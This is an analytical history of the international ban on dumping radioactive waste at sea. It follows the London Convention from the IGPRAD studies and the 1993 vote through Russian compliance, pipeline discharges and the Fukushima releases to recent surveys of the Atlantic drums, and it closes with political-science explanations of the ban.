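In October 1986 the parties gave the new studies to the Inter-Governmental Panel of Experts on Radioactive Waste Disposal at Sea (IGPRAD). By the time the panel finished in 1993, regional treaties had closed large parts of the ocean to radioactive waste, and Russia had admitted that the Soviet Union had been dumping for decades. That November the parties voted 37 to 0, with 5 abstentions, for a binding ban.

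### Seven years of study

The parties took IGPRAD's three questions from the 1985 resolution. The panel had to examine the political, legal, economic and social aspects of dumping, compare it with disposal on land, and decide whether anyone could prove it was harmless. The IAEA kept the technical work on definitions and dose limits.

The panel did not finish its final report until its sixth session, in 1993. On the wider aspects, it found that opposition had grown and that more governments were restricting dumping, either alone or with others in their region. It found that neither sea nor land disposal was better in general, because the comparison depends on the waste and the site. It also concluded that nobody could strictly prove dumping harmless, as the 1985 dose calculations had already implied. None of this overturned the earlier finding that solid low-level waste, dumped under the IAEA's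 rules, posed a very small risk to any one person.

IGPRAD gave the parties seven options and left the choice to them. The options ranged from a permanent ban, through time-limited prohibitions, to letting states resume dumping under controls.

The report also removed the main reason for putting off a decision, which was that IGPRAD had not finished its work. A state that wanted to dump could now argue that the studies were complete and the suspension was over. Its opponents could still reply that the IAEA had not settled how radioactive something had to be before the treaty's rules applied.

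### From absorbing waste to preventing it

While the panel was meeting, the parties were changing how they judged dumping of every kind. Traditionally, scientists had estimated the sea's assimilative capacity, the amount of waste it could absorb without unacceptable harm, and governments had tried to stay below it. The NEA used similar reasoning in 1985 when it concluded that states could dump up to ten times as much in the Atlantic as before.

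The majority moved away from this approach in stages. Hansard records that in 1988 the parties agreed to re-evaluate the burning of hazardous liquid waste at sea. In 1990 they prepared IMO's *Resolution LDC.40(13)* as a contribution to the upcoming United Nations conference on environment and development in Rio de Janeiro. In it, they favoured precaution and prevention over relying on the sea's capacity to absorb waste. They wanted industry to adopt cleaner production methods, which would create less waste.

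The 1990 meeting also dealt with a possible loophole in the suspension. Hollister and others had proposed burying waste in the mud under the deep ocean, and lawyers disagreed about whether that counted as dumping. In resolution LDC.41(13), the parties extended the suspension to repositories "accessed from the sea" but left the legal question open.

Those four words protected some members of the majority. Sweden had voted for the suspension both times, and in 1988 it had opened a repository for low-level waste under the Baltic seabed. The resolution did not cover the repository because its operators reached it by tunnel from the shore.

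In November 1991 the parties adopted a general precautionary approach in resolution LDC.44(14). Governments would take preventive measures when they had reason to believe that something put into the sea was likely to cause harm, even without conclusive evidence of cause and effect.

This weakened Britain's 1983 argument that opponents of dumping should have to prove it unsafe. But a government still needed some reason to expect harm, and the parties did not specify how much harm was enough. The parties also could not rewrite the treaty by resolution, so Article XV still required a scientific or technical basis for amending the annexes.

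In Agenda 21, the programme of action from the June 1992 Rio conference, governments encouraged the parties to the London Convention to speed up their studies on replacing the voluntary moratorium with a ban. This stopped short of calling for a ban, but it was the only one of IGPRAD's seven options that the conference singled out. Although Agenda 21 had no legal force, the parties cited it in their own resolution the following year.

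### Regional bans

Pacific governments had meanwhile carried out the second half of the strategy they adopted in 1982, writing a regional treaty of their own. The 1985 Treaty of Rarotonga made the South Pacific a nuclear-free zone, and its members promised not to dump radioactive waste anywhere in it. In 1986 a broader environmental convention, signed at Nouméa in New Caledonia, prohibited such dumping in the waters of the Pacific islands. France and the United States joined the convention.

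Neither treaty would have stopped Japan's original plan. The Nouméa convention covered the islands' 200-mile (about 370-kilometre) zones and pockets of high seas they enclosed. Japan's chosen site was about 900 kilometres from the Northern Marianas, and Japan was not a party to the convention. The islanders still needed the London Convention to stop Japan from dumping there.

Governments on the Pacific coast of South America agreed to a similar ban in 1989. The countries around the Baltic Sea had banned nearly all dumping there in 1974. Members gave up little under these agreements, since few of them had ever wanted to dump radioactive waste in those waters.

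Nearly all of Europe's dumped waste had gone into the North-East Atlantic. In September 1992 the states of the region signed a new convention, now known as OSPAR, which prohibited dumping low-level and intermediate-level waste. Britain and France insisted on keeping the right to seek an exception, but they could not use it for 15 years from the start of 1993.

*Sea dumping of radioactive waste banned* (Wilkie, 1993), a report in *The Independent*, described Britain, France and Belgium as legally bound by this commitment, although the new convention did not come into force until 1998. The British government nevertheless treated the commitment as settled, and a minister later cited it in Parliament as a moratorium that would last until 2008 (Hansard).

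When the London Convention's parties voted, Britain and France had already agreed not to dump radioactive waste in the Atlantic for 15 years, so a global ban would make no practical difference to them before 2008.

### The Soviet record

The parties had believed since 1983 that nobody was dumping radioactive waste, and Soviet officials had told other governments that their country did not. In September 1991 Andrei Zolotkov, a member of the Soviet parliament from Murmansk, said at a Greenpeace seminar in Moscow that the Soviet fleet had dumped waste around Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago, for years. Russian President Boris Yeltsin then appointed a commission, led by the environmental adviser Aleksei Yablokov, that published a White Paper in the spring of 1993.

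The commission confirmed the story and added much more. The Soviet navy and the icebreaker fleet had dumped liquid waste in the Arctic and the Pacific and sunk containers, barges and whole reactors. Several reactors still held used fuel, a type of high-level waste, which the treaty had banned from the start. Most of those were sunk in the 1960s, before the treaty existed, but in the early 1980s the navy also sank an entire submarine, with the fuel still in its reactors, in about 30 metres of water.

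The White Paper put the activity at 325,000 curies (about 12 PBq), but expert estimates went as high as 2,500,000 curies (about 92 PBq). Much of the gap probably came from the used fuel, since nobody could measure what was inside a sealed reactor on the seabed. The Soviet Union had dumped about a quarter as much radioactivity as all other countries together by the lower figure, and twice as much by the higher one. The IAEA later settled on roughly 39 PBq, or a little over a million curies.

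The disclosure could support either side. A voluntary suspension had not stopped the one state still dumping, which was an argument for a binding rule. But a binding rule had not kept used fuel out of the sea either, and the other parties found out only because Russians told them.

Also, for the first time in ten years, one of the parties was openly dumping and intended to continue. Russia had old submarines to dismantle, and its storage tanks for liquid waste were filling up. Britain had been able to store its drums while it looked for a site, but Russia's Pacific Fleet had no spare storage, and Russia was short of money to build any.

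### 900 cubic metres in the Sea of Japan

On 17 October 1993, four days after Yeltsin ended a visit to Tokyo, a Russian naval tanker released 900 cubic metres of liquid waste into the Sea of Japan. Greenpeace followed and filmed the ship. According to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Nations Vote to Ban Dumping of Nuclear Waste in Oceans*, the incident put nuclear dumping in the headlines. After Japan protested, Russia put off a second release.

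The liquid contained 0.38 curies, or 14 billion becquerels, about as much natural radioactivity as a cube of seawater 105 metres on each side. Britain had dumped almost 300,000 times as much radioactivity in its last operation, in 1982. The October release added about one part in a million to the White Paper's figure for past Soviet dumping.

The dumping therefore posed almost no radiation hazard. The IAEA's recommendations were written for packaged waste and did not justify pumping liquid waste overboard, but this breach of good practice did not change the dose. The Japanese public was alarmed because a neighbour had dumped waste in their fishing waters and more loads were to come. Pacific islanders had made much the same complaint about Japan 13 years earlier.

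### Why Japan and the United States changed sides

Within about two weeks, Japan and the United States had both reversed their policies. On 2 November, Japan's Atomic Energy Commission announced that the country would no longer consider dumping low-level waste at sea. It cited international concern and progress with disposal on land. Around the same time, the Clinton administration said that the United States would support a permanent ban, which it presented as a measure to protect the oceans. Neither government said that scientists had found the risk to be larger than previously thought.

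Historians usually say the Russian release forced Japan's decision, because Tokyo could hardly condemn Russia for dumping while reserving the right to dump too. The dates fit this explanation well, though dates alone can't prove it. Japan had also become much better able to manage without sea disposal. In 1985 its delegation had told the other parties that a small country had to keep that option, but in December 1992 a disposal centre for low-level waste opened at Rokkasho, in the north of the main island.

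The release probably mattered less in the American case, because the Navy and Congress had both turned away from sea disposal in the 1980s. A new president had taken office in January, so nobody in the White House had to defend the old position. The administration probably also hoped to put pressure on Russia, whose Arctic waste worried Alaskans, but this is an inference from American interests at the time.

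By 1993, a ban had come to serve both governments' interests. In 1983, it would have ruled out dumping that they might want to do themselves. Ten years later they had no plans to dump, and the state that a ban would inconvenience most was dumping near their coasts.

The ban was already on the agenda before the October release. A group working on amendments had met in July. On 8 October, nine days before the tanker was filmed, a British official wrote to ask the Hong Kong government whether the colony had any difficulty with the amendments coming up for decision. This letter, the Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *London Convention Consultative Meeting, 5-12 November* (1993), lists radioactive waste as one of three subjects on which officials expected the parties to decide.

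### Britain's position before the meeting

According to the letter, the United Kingdom "will be arguing against a permanent prohibition" on dumping radioactive waste at sea. It had no such objection to the other two amendments, which would ban the dumping of industrial waste and restrict incineration.

In two answers to Parliament, ministers did not reveal that Britain had already decided to oppose the ban. On 25 October, a minister who was asked about Britain's plans said that any proposals would be made in the light of the meeting's discussion of the IGPRAD report (Hansard, 1993). A week later, an MP asked whether the government would support a permanent ban, and was told that Britain would seek to "facilitate the use of the best practical environmental option" for all types of waste (Hansard, 1993). Both answers were compatible with the letter.

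Britain had given up dumping drums in 1988, and the dispute was now about bulky equipment from closed nuclear plants. Britain was considering dumping this equipment at sea in the 1990s and beyond, above all the boilers of its Magnox reactors, the first generation of British nuclear power stations. Wilkie explains that these reactors were due to close within 15 years and that most stood on the coast. Towing the boilers out to deep water on barges would be far cheaper than cutting them up and burying the pieces deep underground.

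British officials had an environmental argument as well as a financial one. Their studies indicated that, for some categories of waste, deep-ocean disposal might do the least damage overall. One official told Wilkie that it would be "irresponsible to foreclose that option now" when the alternatives could turn out worse. This is a fair objection to any permanent ban, and IGPRAD gave it some support by declining to say whether sea or land disposal was better in general. But after ten years of studying the question, the government still said only that sea disposal might be the least damaging option.

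### The meeting of November 1993

The parties met in London from 8 to 12 November. Britain and France proposed that the ban should bind them only until 2008. Neither country intended to dump before then. Their commitment in the North-East Atlantic would also end in 2008, roughly when the Magnox boilers would be ready for disposal.

The majority rejected the Franco-British text, under which the ban would have lapsed for those two states unless the parties agreed on something new. The opponents of dumping had avoided that kind of expiry date in 1985. They instead offered a scientific review within 25 years, after which it would take another amendment to allow dumping again.

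Russia asked to keep dumping until the end of 1995, although Wilkie reported that it proposed to start complying in 1995. According to the Los Angeles Times, the environment minister, Viktor Danilov-Danilyan, said Russia might carry out "one or two dumpings" before it had storage on land. He said it could stop by the end of 1994 with enough foreign help.

Of all the requests for special treatment, Russia's had the strongest practical case, because the waste already existed and the tanks were nearly full. But granting it would have exempted the only state known to be dumping. The parties turned Russia down and called on other governments to help it build treatment and storage facilities.

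Britain also questioned whether the amendment met Article XV, the same objection it had raised against Kiribati and Nauru. The objection was stronger than it had been over the 1983 resolution, because this time the parties were amending the annexes. The 1985 experts had found no scientific or technical grounds for treating the sea differently from other options, and IGPRAD had received no evidence of significant harm from properly managed dumping.

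The wording of the decision suggests the parties knew this was a weak point. When they amended Annex II earlier, they noted in the preamble that amendments had to rest on scientific or technical considerations, and they referred to background material from their scientific working group (London Dumping Convention texts, held by the University of Oregon). The preamble to IMO's *Resolution LC.51(16)* (1993) has no such statement. The parties cited the precautionary approach, the encouragement from Rio and the "conclusions and the options" in IGPRAD's report, but did not specify which conclusions called for a ban.

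That doesn't make the amendment invalid. IGPRAD had considered a good deal of science, and a government could regard uncertainty about the deep sea, or the large collective dose, as a scientific consideration. The treaty had never specified who was to judge, and the parties did so by voting.

The parties voted on 12 November. The Los Angeles Times put the treaty's membership at 71, so the 37 votes in favour came from just over half of the parties. But the rule counted only those present. If only the 42 states that took part in the vote were present, the amendment needed 28 votes and would have passed without Japan and the United States. Their support still mattered because either of them could have opted out and kept the right to dump.

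The table shows how the main states that had dumped, or had planned to resume, voted on the three occasions.

| State | 1983 suspension | 1985 extension | 1993 ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Against | Against | For |
| Japan | Against | Abstained | For |
| United Kingdom | Against | Against | Abstained |
| France | Abstained | Against | Abstained |
| Belgium | Not in the roll call | Abstained | Abstained |
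| Soviet Union, then Russia | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| All states (for–against–abstained) | 19–6–5 | 25–6–7 | 37–0–5 |

China was the fifth state to abstain in 1993. It had no dumping on record, but it had nuclear weapons and was starting up its first power reactors, so it may have wanted to keep the option of dumping. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all of them nuclear-weapon states, only the United States did not abstain. The ban required Belgium, like Britain and France, to give up little before 2008.

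Abstaining was an easy choice for all five, because a no vote would not have defeated the amendment and a state that abstained could still opt out during the next 100 days. The meeting's Dutch chairman said the result was important even though it was not unanimous. The Netherlands had voted against the first suspension.

According to Hansard (1993), a British minister later told Parliament that the delegation had made no formal statement at the meeting. The minister said it had fully supported the bans on industrial waste and incineration, and had been able to report that Britain had already ended both practices. Britain was thus voting to prohibit things it no longer did, as Sweden and Spain had done on radioactive waste.

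### What the parties agreed

In the main change, the parties broadened the Annex I entry on high-level waste to "Radioactive wastes or other radioactive matter" and deleted the section of Annex II that had let states issue special permits for other radioactive waste. Kiribati and Nauru had proposed this ten years earlier. The change took effect on 20 February 1994.

The parties also closed a loophole in Annex I, which had always contained an exception for substances that the sea quickly makes harmless by physical, chemical or biological processes. A government might have argued that dilution does this to low-level waste, especially to a short-lived substance or a small amount of tritium, so the parties wrote that the exception does not apply to radioactive matter.

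The ban does not apply to materials with *de minimis* levels of radioactivity, meaning levels too trivial to regulate. The resolution gives sewage sludge and mud from dredging as examples. The parties had asked the IAEA in 1985 to work on this lower limit. Once the IAEA had defined the levels and the parties had adopted them, these materials would be subject to the treaty's ordinary rules. The IAEA had not finished by 1993, so the parties agreed to use two of its existing publications as interim guidance.

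One of them, Safety Series 89, sets out the IAEA's general principles for deciding when a source of radiation is too trivial to control. Regulators could exempt an activity if it gave no individual more than about 10 microsieverts a year and one year of it led to a collective dose of no more than about 1 person-sievert. They could also accept a higher collective dose if they showed that exemption was the best option.

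These figures make an interesting test of the dumping that the parties had just banned. Holliday's team had put the highest individual dose from all past dumping in the North-East Atlantic at 0.8 microsieverts a year, less than a tenth of the trivial level. On the collective dose the result is the opposite. The Expanded Panel had estimated that each further year of dumping would cause 100 cases of death or severe harm, which at the risk factors of the time corresponds to about

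100 ÷ 0.0165 ≈ 6,000 person-sieverts

or 6,000 times the IAEA's figure, so a government could not have used the exemption to bring the old operations back.

The parties kept the suspension in place for burying waste under the seabed from ships, "until such time as the Parties determine otherwise". They were still considering whether such burial counted as dumping under the treaty. They also promised to try to help countries with "special problems" in disposing of radioactive waste safely. The wording is general, but only Russia had described such a problem to the meeting.

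Finally, the parties reaffirmed that, for any state that opted out, the voluntary suspension of 1985 would continue until the amendment entered into force. This replaced the original condition, under which the suspension would have ended once the studies were complete. A state that rejected the ban could still legally issue permits for low-level waste, but the other parties would keep asking it not to.

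## Did the practising states comply, and what did the ban leave out?

The parties had until 20 February 1994 to opt out of the ban. Of the five that had abstained, Belgium, Britain, China and France let the deadline pass and so were bound. Russia filed a declaration opting out two days before the deadline. The official text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendments to Annexes I and II of the Convention* (1995) lists Russia as the only exception.

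In 2015 the IMO said it knew of no report of deliberate radioactive dumping by any party since the ban. Russia did not formally accept the ban until 2005, and it stopped dumping largely because other countries helped pay for somewhere else to put the waste.

### The four that accepted

Britain hesitated before accepting the ban. On 1 December 1993 a minister told Parliament that the government was considering the implications of the decision and had "no immediate plans" to dump (Hansard, 1993). The following February the agriculture minister, Gillian Shephard, argued that controlled dumping of some radioactive waste did no environmental harm and was the "best practicable" option. The government accepted the ban anyway, because "the weight of international opinion" meant that dumping was no longer practical. *Russian Dumping in the Sea of Japan* (Lavine, 1996), a law journal article, takes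 the February statements from a trade newsletter, which also reported that China would comply.

Britain accepted the ban, although its view of the science had not changed. Opting out would have put it alongside Russia, and Britain had already promised not to dump in the North-East Atlantic before 2008.

At a meeting in 1997, Britain and France gave up the right to seek an exception in that region. France renounced dumping "for good", and Britain said it no longer wanted to keep the option of an exception. OSPAR (1998) welcomed both statements in the decision that followed. Both countries had elected new governments that spring, which may have made the change easier.

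A year earlier, Lavine had been sceptical of the ban, arguing that Britain, France and Japan still wanted to dump, that only public opinion stopped them, and that the ban would not restrain them if opinion softened. The 1997 statements count against the claim that they still wanted to dump, at least as a description of official policy. Nobody has been able to test whether the ban would restrain them, because no country's public has wanted dumping to resume.

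### Russia's tankers and treatment plants

In late 1993 the Russian Far East had no plant to treat low-level liquid waste, and the two tankers in which the navy stored it were full. Lavine cites an estimate that dismantling old submarines produced 5,000 tons of this waste a year. One of the tankers, the *TNT-5*, was in such bad condition that even towing it risked an accident. Russia's environment ministry had approved the October 1993 release because it considered a leak in harbour worse, since that would have concentrated the waste near people.

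In May 1993, before that release, Russia had asked Japan to help create a $100 million fund for processing and storing the waste. Japan became much more interested in October. Its foreign minister, Tsutomu Hata, telephoned his Russian counterpart, indicated that Japan might help with disposal, and warned that a second release would wreck the countries' new relationship. Russia called off the second release within days.

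The best-known result was the *Landysh*, a floating treatment plant on a 65-metre barge. A Russian shipyard built it with Japanese money and finished it in 1998, and it entered service in 2000 at Bolshoy Kamen, near Vladivostok. It removes radioactive substances from the water using filters, ion exchange and reverse osmosis. Workers then mix the concentrated residue with cement in 200-litre drums, much as the European states did before dumping their waste in the Atlantic. The plant can treat up to 7,000 cubic metres a year, nearly eight times the volume of the October release.

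Norway and the United States also helped Russia build treatment capacity, including a plant at Murmansk, but the work ran late. At the parties' meeting in October 1999, the Russian delegation said that Russia was keeping to a national moratorium on dumping but would not accept the ban until the plants were running. Russia was dismantling submarines under disarmament agreements, which produced more liquid waste than it could easily process or store. The United States, Japan and Britain urged Russia to accept the ban soon, according to IMO's *Report of the Twenty-First Consultative Meeting* (1999).

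Russia accepted the ban in 2005, eleven years after it opted out. Nuclear Engineering International reported that all 81 parties had by then committed to the ban.

Lavine attributed Russia's restraint to Japanese money rather than to any threat of sanctions. The order of events supports this, because Russia stopped dumping years before it was legally required to, and accepted the requirement once it could meet it. But the vote may have made the aid easier to arrange. The parties had called on other governments to help, and Russia's opt-out gave them a reason to ask about progress at later meetings.

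Russia got more attention by dumping one load than it had by asking for money, so paying for the plants risked encouraging other governments to create a problem before asking for help. But Russia's waste and decaying tankers were real, and refusing to pay would not have emptied the tankers.

### How anyone would know

The treaty has no inspectors, so a government that dumps secretly can leave the waste out of its reports. In 1989, Soviet experts declared that their country "has not dumped, is not dumping and does not plan to dump" radioactive waste at sea. Lavine quotes a Russian newspaper that described the dumping as an open secret by then, but this did not lead to a case against the Soviet Union in London.

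The Convention is particularly weak on naval ships. It does not apply directly to vessels with sovereign immunity, which include warships and naval tankers. Governments only have to ensure that these vessels act in keeping with the Convention's purpose. Outsiders could not board the Soviet navy's ships to check.

Greenpeace caught the October 1993 release mainly because Russia had said in a government report that it would continue dumping. After reading the report, the group sent a ship from northern Japan on 7 October and waited nine days for the tanker to appear. Russia had also notified the IAEA, and the tanker's cargo carried nuclear symbols. A ship whose owners wanted to hide it would have been much harder to find.

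Records from ports and shipyards, or a witness such as Zolotkov, would be more useful for detecting new dumping than a search of the seabed. In 2025 a French-led expedition spent almost four weeks at a known Atlantic dump site and mapped 3,355 drums, under 2% of the roughly 200,000 in the region. An inspector would have almost no chance of finding a few new drums at an unknown position.

The IAEA's inventory of past dumping also depends on governments. The last update ran from 2007 to 2015. According to IMO, the agency told the parties' 2024 meeting that it needed a request from them to begin another. It said it would then collect official data from governments and check the draft with each of them. This process can turn up old records, as Britain's searches did in the 1990s, but it cannot force a government to disclose anything.

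Self-reporting can draw the most scrutiny to the governments that report properly. At the 1999 meeting, the parties thanked Japan for a thorough report on non-radioactive waste it had dumped. The Netherlands and Germany then said the material was industrial waste, which the treaty prohibited dumping. IMO recorded different views on what counted as industrial waste and no agreement that Japan had broken the rules.

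The absence of reported radioactive dumping since 1993 is therefore only moderate evidence that none took place. Officials could also have said that no dumping was reported from 1983 to 1990, when the Soviet Union was dumping. Better evidence is that Russia, the main known offender, acquired treatment plants, and the other former dumping states found ways to keep their waste on land.

### Waste that leaves by pipe

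The Convention defines dumping as deliberate disposal from ships, aircraft, platforms or other man-made structures at sea, so it doesn't count discharges piped from a factory or reactor on shore. OSPAR notes that neither its own ban nor the global one applies to authorised discharges from land, or to waste from the normal operation of offshore installations.

Those discharges can be much larger than anything dumped in drums. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the British reprocessing plant at Sellafield discharged about 41 PBq of caesium-137 into the Irish Sea, most of it in the 1970s. The caesium alone had almost as much radioactivity as all the waste that European states dumped in the North-East Atlantic. It also went into a shallow sea with fisheries, while the drums were dumped in the deep ocean.

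The French reprocessing plant at La Hague, on the Channel coast, discharged around 10 PBq of tritium in a typical recent year. OSPAR puts the tritium in all the waste dumped in the North-East Atlantic at 15.6 PBq, which La Hague would match in less than two years at that rate.

| Release | Period | Activity (TBq) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All European dumping in the North-East Atlantic | 1949–1982 | 42,400 |
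| Sellafield, caesium-137 only | 1950s–1990s | about 41,000 |
| La Hague, tritium only | One typical recent year | about 10,000 |
| Fukushima treated water, tritium only | One year, at the rate of the October–November 2026 release | about 11 |
| Russian tanker in the Sea of Japan | October 1993 | 0.014 |

The table does not rank the releases by harm, since swallowing a becquerel of caesium-137 gives a person several hundred times the dose from a becquerel of tritium. But the ban that Britain and France accepted, after resisting one for ten years, did not cover their largest radioactive releases to the sea.

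The practising states would have found a ban on pipeline discharges much harder to accept. Unlike drums of solid waste, liquid waste from a reprocessing plant comes out in large volumes every day, and the plant must treat, store or discharge it to keep operating. In 1998, North-East Atlantic states separately agreed to reduce radioactive discharges from land progressively, which allowed plants to keep operating under permits.

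The Convention also has an emergency exception. A party can permit banned waste to be dumped if the waste poses an unacceptable risk to human health and there is no other feasible solution, but it must first consult the countries likely to be affected. A government with a tanker like the *TNT-5* in its harbour might try to use this exception.

Interim rules had covered mud and other material with trivial radioactivity since 1993. In October 1999 the parties used the IAEA's work to adopt guidelines for deciding which material qualified as trivially radioactive. Until the IAEA completed further guidance, a government that relied on its own assessment to dump such material on the high seas was supposed to report its criteria, according to IMO.

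### The water from Fukushima

The distinction between dumping waste from a ship and discharging it through a pipe became the subject of an international dispute after Japan decided to release treated water from the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. A tsunami wrecked the plant in 2011, and contact with the damaged fuel has contaminated water there ever since. Japan asked Russia in 2011 to send the barge *Landysh* to help, but it never left its wharf.

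The treatment system at Fukushima removes most of the radioactive substances from the water but leaves the tritium, which is part of the water molecules. The operator, TEPCO, dilutes the treated water with seawater and releases it about a kilometre offshore through a tunnel under the seabed. *Fukushima N-Plant Starts New Round of Treated Water Release* (nuclear-news, 2026), citing the Jiji news agency, reports that TEPCO planned to release 62,400 tonnes, measured before dilution, in the year to March 2027.

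By 13 November 2026, TEPCO had released about 196,000 tonnes of Fukushima wastewater in 25 rounds since August 2023. The latest round released 7,835 tonnes, containing about 1.4 TBq of tritium. These figures come from *Japan's cumulative release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater tops 190,000 tonnes* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The tanks still held about 1.22 million tonnes at the end of October. At the planned rate, emptying them would take almost 20 years even if no more water became contaminated.

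That one round contained about 100 times as much activity as the liquid the Russian tanker released in 1993. It was not necessarily 100 times as dangerous, because most of the activity at Fukushima is tritium. The Russian liquid came from servicing submarine reactors and probably contained more harmful substances. Under the ban, a ship could lawfully dump the Fukushima water only if the water qualified for the exemption for trivial radioactivity. Japan does not need that exemption if the tunnel is part of a facility on land.

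South Korea raised Japan's planned release of contaminated water at a meeting of the treaty's experts in April 2021. China and Greenpeace also expressed concern, but Japan replied that the matter was "not up for discussion" there, according to Moon's report in the South Korean newspaper *Asia Economy*, *Ministry of Oceans and Fisheries Raises Issue of Japan's Contaminated Water Discharge*.

The parties were still arguing about the discharge when they met in 2024. China said it violated the "objective and spirit" of the Convention and its 1996 Protocol, the later treaty that keeps the ban. South Korea wanted Japan to share all its information and the IAEA to monitor the process thoroughly. Russia asked for monitoring data from before and after each release and offered to take part in international monitoring.

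Japan answered that the treaty did not cover discharges from land and that the IAEA had found in 2023 that the radiation effects would be negligible. France agreed that this was the wrong forum. Britain supported the release and pointed out that nuclear plants around the world routinely discharge tritium in water. Australia, Canada, Sweden and the United States said they were confident in the monitoring. The parties noted these views and invited governments to keep sharing information, according to IMO, but did not decide whether the treaty covered the release.

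Japan has the simpler reading of the treaty, since the water comes from a plant on land. China could argue that a tunnel ending a kilometre offshore is a "man-made structure at sea", but that reading would also cover the many coastal factories whose pipes end under water. China's appeal to the treaty's purpose is harder to dismiss, because if the aim is to protect the sea, it matters little whether the water comes from a ship or from land.

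National interests explain much of which side each state took. In 1993 Japan protested when Russia released a small amount of radioactivity near Japanese fishing grounds, and 30 years later Japan's neighbours made a similar complaint about Japan. Russia and China had both declined to vote for the ban. If the parties extended the treaty to discharges from land, Britain and France would have to defend their own pipelines. Other states with nuclear power stations, including China and South Korea, would have to defend their discharges too, which limits how far the critics can take the legal argument.

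China got more from bargaining directly with Japan. It had restricted imports of Japanese seafood, and in September 2024 Japan agreed with the IAEA to allow additional monitoring. Experts from China, South Korea and Switzerland took part in the first sampling. China said it would begin to adjust its import restrictions after the extra monitoring.

### The 25-year study and the drums today

The 1993 amendment required the parties to complete a scientific study of low-level waste and review the ban by 20 February 2019. They finished in September 2016. The work was mainly a review of existing studies, and by late 2015 no party had expressed interest in changing the ban, according to IMO. The parties agreed that they had fulfilled the requirement and kept the ban in place, according to IMO's *38th Consultative Meeting of Contracting Parties (London Convention 1972)* (2016). The next review is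 due by February 2044.

The parties had fairly reassuring evidence about the Atlantic sites. The NEA's research programme ended in 1995 without finding environmental harm, and OSPAR reports that its calculated doses to the public were 0.002% of the recommended limit. If the limit is 1 millisievert a year, that is 0.02 microsieverts a year, a fortieth of the highest dose Holliday's team calculated. Only a few expeditions followed. CNRS News, a magazine of the French national research centre, reported that scientists did not know how the drums were spread across the seabed or what condition they were in.

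A French-led project called NODSSUM set out to fill this gap. In June and July 2025, its scientists used a robot submarine to map drums over 163 square kilometres, nearly 5,000 metres down. Some drums had corroded, and animals had colonised others. The first checks of their samples found no radiation anomalies, according to IN2P3's *Unprecedented mapping of radioactive barrels in the North-East Atlantic*.

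The team returned in May and June 2026 with a crewed submersible, the *Nautile*, and made 20 dives. Several drums were badly deteriorated and some had leaked their contents. CNRS's *Radioactive waste dumped in the Atlantic* (2026) reports that levels of radioactive substances typical of the waste were higher than the scientists expected for the area, but low enough that they could handle the samples without major precautions. Subatech's *NODSSUM* (2026), an account by one of the participating laboratories, reports that early results showed no significant contamination of the environment. These findings are compatible, since a leak can raise levels beside a drum without spreading far. However, ease of handling is a poor guide to the dose an animal gets from living on a drum. The scientists took water, mud and animals back to their laboratories to measure how far the radioactivity had travelled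 and how much marine life had absorbed.

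## Why did a finding of small risk not decide the outcome?

The experts' 1985 report did not persuade the parties to let dumping resume, and in 1993 they banned it, although every review had found the risk to any one person very small. Political scientists usually explain environmental treaties by the power of the leading states, the interests of the parties or the influence of scientists. Ringius (2001), in *Radioactive Waste Disposal at Sea*, argued that none of these explains the case satisfactorily and scholars had overlooked the importance of ideas.

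### Ideas and the people who spread them

Ringius starts from public ideas, which are widely accepted beliefs about what is wrong in society and how best to fix it. Unlike a private worry or an interest group's demand, a public idea concerns everyone's welfare, and it stays fairly stable as long as most people share it. Policy entrepreneurs are people who push a problem onto the agenda and promote a solution. Ringius found them in governments and international organisations as well as in campaign groups. Ringius argues that when they work together across borders, they can change a treaty even if scientists and powerful states support the existing policy.

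On radioactive waste, the idea was roughly that the sea is fragile and belongs to everyone, so nobody should use it as a dump. Someone who believes this objects to the dumping itself, so a lower estimate of the radiation dose doesn't answer the objection. That would help explain why the 1985 report had so little effect.

Ringius (1997) made a bolder claim in an earlier article, *Environmental NGOs and Regime Change*, concluding that one global environmental group's actions were decisive, "independent of state interests or epistemic communities" (networks of experts). The article lists four things such a group can do: mobilise public opinion, build coalitions across borders, check whether states keep their commitments, and argue for precaution. Greenpeace did all four. It got the dinghies onto television, worked with small delegations in London, filmed the Russian tanker and pressed the parties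 to be cautious.

It is harder to show that Greenpeace was decisive. The IAEA lists regional bans on radioactive dumping in the Baltic in 1974 and the Mediterranean in 1976, so some governments had turned against the practice in their own waters before the campaign began, with the *Rainbow Warrior* first going after the *Gem* in 1978. Two Pacific states proposed a global ban, and Davis and other Americans wrote the states' scientific paper. Officials in Denmark's environmental agency pushed for an immediate ban. These facts fit the book's account of a coalition of officials and campaigners better than the article's account of a single group.

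Greenpeace probably mattered most to what happened in the Atlantic. It approached the unions, and without it the British ship might have sailed in 1983. Kiribati and Nauru might well have made the same proposal without Greenpeace.

British officials already expected a decision on the ban nine days before Greenpeace filmed the Russian tanker's release. The film probably helped to change Japan's vote, but the amendment would have passed without Japan. Greenpeace's own history, *1993*, describes the ban as following from the group's action against the tanker. It also describes the London Dumping Convention, which was then 21 years old, as a new document that countries agreed to afterwards.

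The book also treats interests more carefully than the article does. In it, Ringius writes that ideas alone cannot explain how a treaty develops, and that scholars should study how ideas and interests work together. Mirza, who reviewed the book, took it to show that "powerful but highly oversimplified public ideas" can create and change such agreements under certain conditions.

Reducing the problem to people using the sea as a dump may be part of the reason the parties banned drums and left pipes alone. A drum falling off a ship is an obvious example of dumping, and it is easy to film. A pipe from a reprocessing plant is much less visible, although Sellafield's pipe released about as much radioactivity in caesium alone as all the European drums contained. Another reason is that Britain and France would have fought much harder to keep their pipes than to keep dumping drums.

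### A theory about experts

An epistemic community is a network of specialists who share an understanding of what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a view of what governments should do. The political scientist Peter Haas did most to develop the theory that such networks shape treaties. Governments facing a technical problem often don't know what will happen, or even which policy would serve them best, so they turn to specialists. If the specialists agree and have posts in several governments, those governments' policies should converge on their advice.

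Radiation protection specialists seem to have been well placed to shape the outcome. They used the same principles and similar models, and some of the leading ones served both their own governments and international bodies. If they had shaped the outcome, support for the suspension should have fallen after they reported in 1985.

The report came out between the votes of 1983 and 1985, so comparing them gives a rough test of whether it changed governments' positions. Twenty-eight states took part in both votes. Brazil, Japan, the Netherlands and West Germany moved towards the suspension, while Argentina, Canada, France and Portugal moved away from it. Seventeen of the 28 voted in favour each time, so the sponsors made no net gain among them.

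The total still rose from 19 to 25 because more governments took part. Ten states that had not voted in 1983 did so in 1985, and eight of them supported the suspension. Two earlier supporters, Morocco and Nigeria, did not take part in 1985.

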